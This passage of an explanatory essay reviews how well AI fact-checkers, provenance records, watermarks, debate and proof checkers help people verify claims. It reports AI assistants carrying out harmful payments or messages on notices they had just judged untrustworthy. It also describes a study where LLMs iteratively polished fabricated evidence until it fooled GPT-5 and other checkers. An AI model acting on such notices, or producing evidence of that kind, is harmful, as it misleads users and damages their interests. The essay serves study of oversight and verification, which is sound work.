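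| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may differ from the claim people care about |

Suppose Donut Lab published a photograph of its motorcycle with a valid record from the camera. The record would be good evidence that a camera took the picture, but it would not help anyone determine what was inside the battery.

### How accurate are AI fact-checkers?

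Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok or to the account of Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%.

Those figures look better given that the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. A more worrying result is that, for 13.6% of all the posts both bots rated, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. Someone who asked only one bot would not have known that they disagreed.

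*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or indicate that it lacked information. The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. A model's score falls both when it fails to use a label that applies and when it uses one that doesn't.

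Standard models answering from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning hardly helped, but web search helped moderately. When the researchers also supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model reached 0.90.

However, the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the collection normally contained the article about the claim being checked. The high score therefore shows that a model can find a professional's answer and repeat it. This is useful because people keep repeating old falsehoods, but it wouldn't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet, such as one about a battery announced this morning.

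Scores also depend on the choice of labels. A model that rates a claim "mostly true" when PolitiFact rated it "half true" gets no credit, though a reader would hardly be misled. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that a small system that searched the live web was right on 76.4% of claims in a different test, compared with 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence. Most of these models are now old and newer ones may do better, so the percentages are less likely to last than the benefit of good evidence.

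Pictures are harder to look up than statements. During the 2026 war in the Middle East, X users asked Grok whether images were genuine. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers.

### What happens when the checker is wrong?

A checker can be right most of the time without making its users better judges. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines, yet people who saw its verdicts were no better overall at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. Human fact-checks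 did improve people's judgement.

ChatGPT makes fewer mistakes now than it did in 2023, but people still follow its remaining mistakes. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' agreement with an AI system on fact-checking questions rose by 16.7 percentage points after they saw its answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people working with an LLM were no more accurate than the LLM alone, so the people weren't catching its errors.

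The help can still be useful. Conner-Simons reports in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that the 67 people in the month-long chatbot study described earlier were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news while the chatbot was helping them. They had trouble when they had to judge without it.

A wrong verdict can also spread further than the claim it was meant to correct. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft Community Note that disputed genuine protest footage shown by MSNBC. X's system never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. The screenshots looked like a fact-check, so readers had no reason to ask whether the note had been approved.

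### Fabricated evidence

An AI fact-checker judges a claim by the material it reads, so a dishonest claimant can try to supply that material. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,800 false claims based on real news articles.

For each claim, one LLM drafted supporting evidence, a second criticised it, and a third rewrote it to meet the criticism. For the claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone signals across Latin America, the first draft was a comment from a surprised social media user. After three rounds, it had become a report that Chile's national broadcaster had interviewed astronomers about the danger.

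The models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or lower as correct. The table gives the share of correct ratings for the subtlest false claims.

| Evidence shown with the claim | GPT-5 | Qwen-turbo | Qwen-turbo without its reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| First drafts | 99.0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| After one round of rewriting | 38.8% | 43.4% | 69.5% |
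| After three rounds | 25.6% | 29.4% | 55.0% |

Clumsy evidence made GPT-5 slightly less likely to accept the claims, while polished evidence led it to accept most of them. Reasoning made Qwen-turbo easier to mislead, perhaps because it checked the evidence carefully and found it consistent.

The experiment was harder for the models than ordinary use would be. The prompt asked them to judge from the evidence provided, and they couldn't look up whether the broadcast existed. Two human experts, also working without a search engine, found 89.5% of a sample of the evidence credible. The experiment also included no true claims, so a model that accepts any claim backed by convincing evidence would fail it, but might still do well where most evidence is genuine.

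The lack of true claims in the test also weakens the case for the proposed remedy, in which another LLM reads the evidence first and attaches a warning. The best version raised GPT-5's score in the bottom row from 25.6% to 64.4%. But that LLM was told to warn about any evidence implying that the claim was true, which would include honest evidence for a true claim. The results therefore don't show whether the warnings improved discernment or only made the models more suspicious.

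A tool that can search could look for the broadcast and find that no reliable outlet mentions it. This works only if the tool gives more weight to reliable outlets than to unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in reliability and, separately, in popularity.

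If a model took reliability into account, it would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The models did so 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Popularity influenced them about twice as much as reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at changing their answers towards the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

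Missing information about the sites was only part of the problem. When the researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability first, the ratings agreed moderately well with expert ratings (a correlation of 0.41), but the models then only partly used them. Asking for the rating still helped a little, so a developer could improve a fact-checker somewhat by adding one instruction.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, found a similar gap between judging and acting in AI assistants that can make payments or send messages. The assistants rated the credibility of false notices and were then asked to act on them. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy. A warning cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the model completed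 from 89% to 48%.

### Why checking costs more than writing

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs write misleading articles and scored how much trouble each article would cause a fact-checker deciding what to check first. The scores covered the number of specific claims, the potential harm, how authoritative the sources looked, how closely the article resembled real journalism, and how much work it would take to verify.

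Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and having an AI agent check it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from about 4 to 169 depending on the model. A thousand articles from the cheapest model would cost about $1.30 to write and about $216 to check.

That is still little money for a platform. A bigger problem is the articles that an agent can't resolve at any price. Many of the invented articles combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with experts who don't exist. A search can confirm that the institution is real, but not that nobody there ever said such a thing. Finding that out may take a phone call or access to private records, which cost far more than 18 cents.

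### Two AI systems arguing before a layperson

An exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* also suggests that seeing arguments for both possible answers helps people notice when the LLM is wrong. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed a formal version of this in 2018, called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner.

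Debate rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, because the opponent has an incentive to find it and point it out. Debate should be especially useful against paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A campaigner with ten true but alarming facts about a safe vaccine can mislead someone who hears nothing else, but an opponent can supply the facts the campaigner left out.

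*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, a set-up the researchers call consultancy.

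| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the group started below 50%, so random guessing would have produced nearly nine of the 16 points gained. With only about 90 people in that group, the final score of 57.6% could also have come from guessing. The pooled result, which includes people who read a debate before a group discussion, is more convincing. In that sample, 61.3% chose correctly. Among those at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% did. Discussing the debate with others added nothing, but combining separate votes seemed to help.

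In an earlier paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 also raised people's accuracy, by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Having someone contradict the persuader helped modestly in both experiments, but about four in ten people in the 2026 experiment were still wrong after a debate.

AI judges gained less consistently. In the 2026 experiments, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate may also work less well as the debaters become more capable than their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research comparing several ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate worked better than the other methods, but every method worked less well as the stronger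 system improved.

Debate also assumes that a debater is worse at arguing for something it doesn't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They defined a model's "belief" as the position it gave consistently when they repeated and reworded a question. Models won more often when they argued for that position, as debate assumes. But when another LLM compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against the model's position higher, particularly for clarity and relevance.

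The judges in that study were all LLMs, and it had no right answers to compare their verdicts against, so it can't show that the true side wins. But if people respond as the LLMs did, a layperson who marks debaters on the quality of their writing may favour the one arguing against its own view. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage, so a fair debate needs both sides to write at the same time.

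### Where a text or picture came from

A provenance record describes how a file was made or changed, but unlike a fact-checker, it doesn't assess whether the file's claims are true. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file, adds details of how and when it made or changed the file, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the record.

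The record is attached to the file, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites remove it when users upload a picture. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing record. A valid record shows what the signer recorded, which is only as reliable as the signer.

A watermark is part of the content. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple one for text in 2023. Before an LLM picks each word, a secret rule based on the previous word randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, and the LLM favours green words. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green, give or take 7. A text with 140 green words is almost certainly watermarked, since fewer than one ordinary text in 100 million would have so many. If editing reduces the count to 120, the evidence is much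 weaker, because about one ordinary text in 350 would have at least that many.

The developer has to add the watermark in the first place. A propagandist running an open model at home can leave it out.

The European Union has required marks of this kind since Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of AI generators must mark the text, images, audio and video they produce in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. An amendment gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it was made with AI. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label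 if an editor has checked it and the paper takes responsibility for it.

Labeling text as AI-generated makes people more doubtful but no better at telling true from false. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in experiments published in 2024. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, even when a human had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. An AI label may not make arguments any less persuasive. When Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, nearly everyone believed the label, but the messages were just as persuasive with it as without it.

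Labels about truth work better than labels about origin. In an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans, warnings on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. But somebody has to find out that a headline is false before adding a warning, whereas a program can attach an origin label automatically.

### Proofs that anyone can run

In mathematics, a machine can check an argument completely. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The result does not depend on the cues that mislead human readers, such as the author's reputation, the style of the proof or how plausible it sounds.

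In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle to answer a question the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked about factorials. (The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) The question asks whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, while a + b exceeds n by a certain margin. The systems produced a proof in Lean that the answer is yes. Anyone can download the proof and run the check without understanding any of it or trusting Barreto, OpenAI or Harmonic.

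But Erdős's wording left a loophole. If b equals n, then n! × (a + b − n)! becomes n! × a!, which equals a! × b!. Every number divides itself, so the answer is trivially yes. The version the AI systems proved rules this out by requiring a and b to be well below n. Lean would also have accepted a proof of the trivial version, because it checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, not whether that statement is the one people had in mind.

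A layperson must therefore still trust that somebody has compared the formal statement with the original question. This takes much less trust than accepting the proof on someone's word, because the statement is a few lines long, however long the proof is, and any specialist who reads it can object. The layperson also relies on the definitions and assumptions in the file, and on the kernel having no serious bugs. Other programmers have written separate kernels that can check the same proof, and the kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

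Few of the claims people worry about have this form. Lean could confirm a calculation of how much energy a battery would store if its chemistry worked as described, but someone would still have to measure the battery.

### Who checks the checker?

When a verification tool reports that a story is false, a user who can't check the story usually can't check the verdict either. Using a second tool helps only if it would catch the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same web pages.

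The best evidence that a machine checker is reliable, as with a human expert, is its track record on questions whose answers people can check later. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that users won't reliably compile that record themselves, so someone else has to record the results and publish them.

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge an automated checker. Suppose a checker correctly flags 90% of false stories and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On a test where half the stories are false, 90% of the stories it flags are false. On a news feed where only 5% are false, out of every 100 stories it flags an average of 4.5 false ones and 9.5 true ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are mistaken. Users need both error rates, measured on stories the developer didn't choose, and a separate result for stories that come with fabricated evidence.

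Outsiders can do this only if the operator lets them. X publishes Community Notes and the code that scores them, so researchers know that most notes never appear on posts. Grok's replies on X are also public, which allowed Renault and colleagues to compare them with the verdicts of human fact-checkers. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that versions of Grok accessed through its API, a direct connection for software, agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so someone who saw only the API results would have trusted the bot too much.
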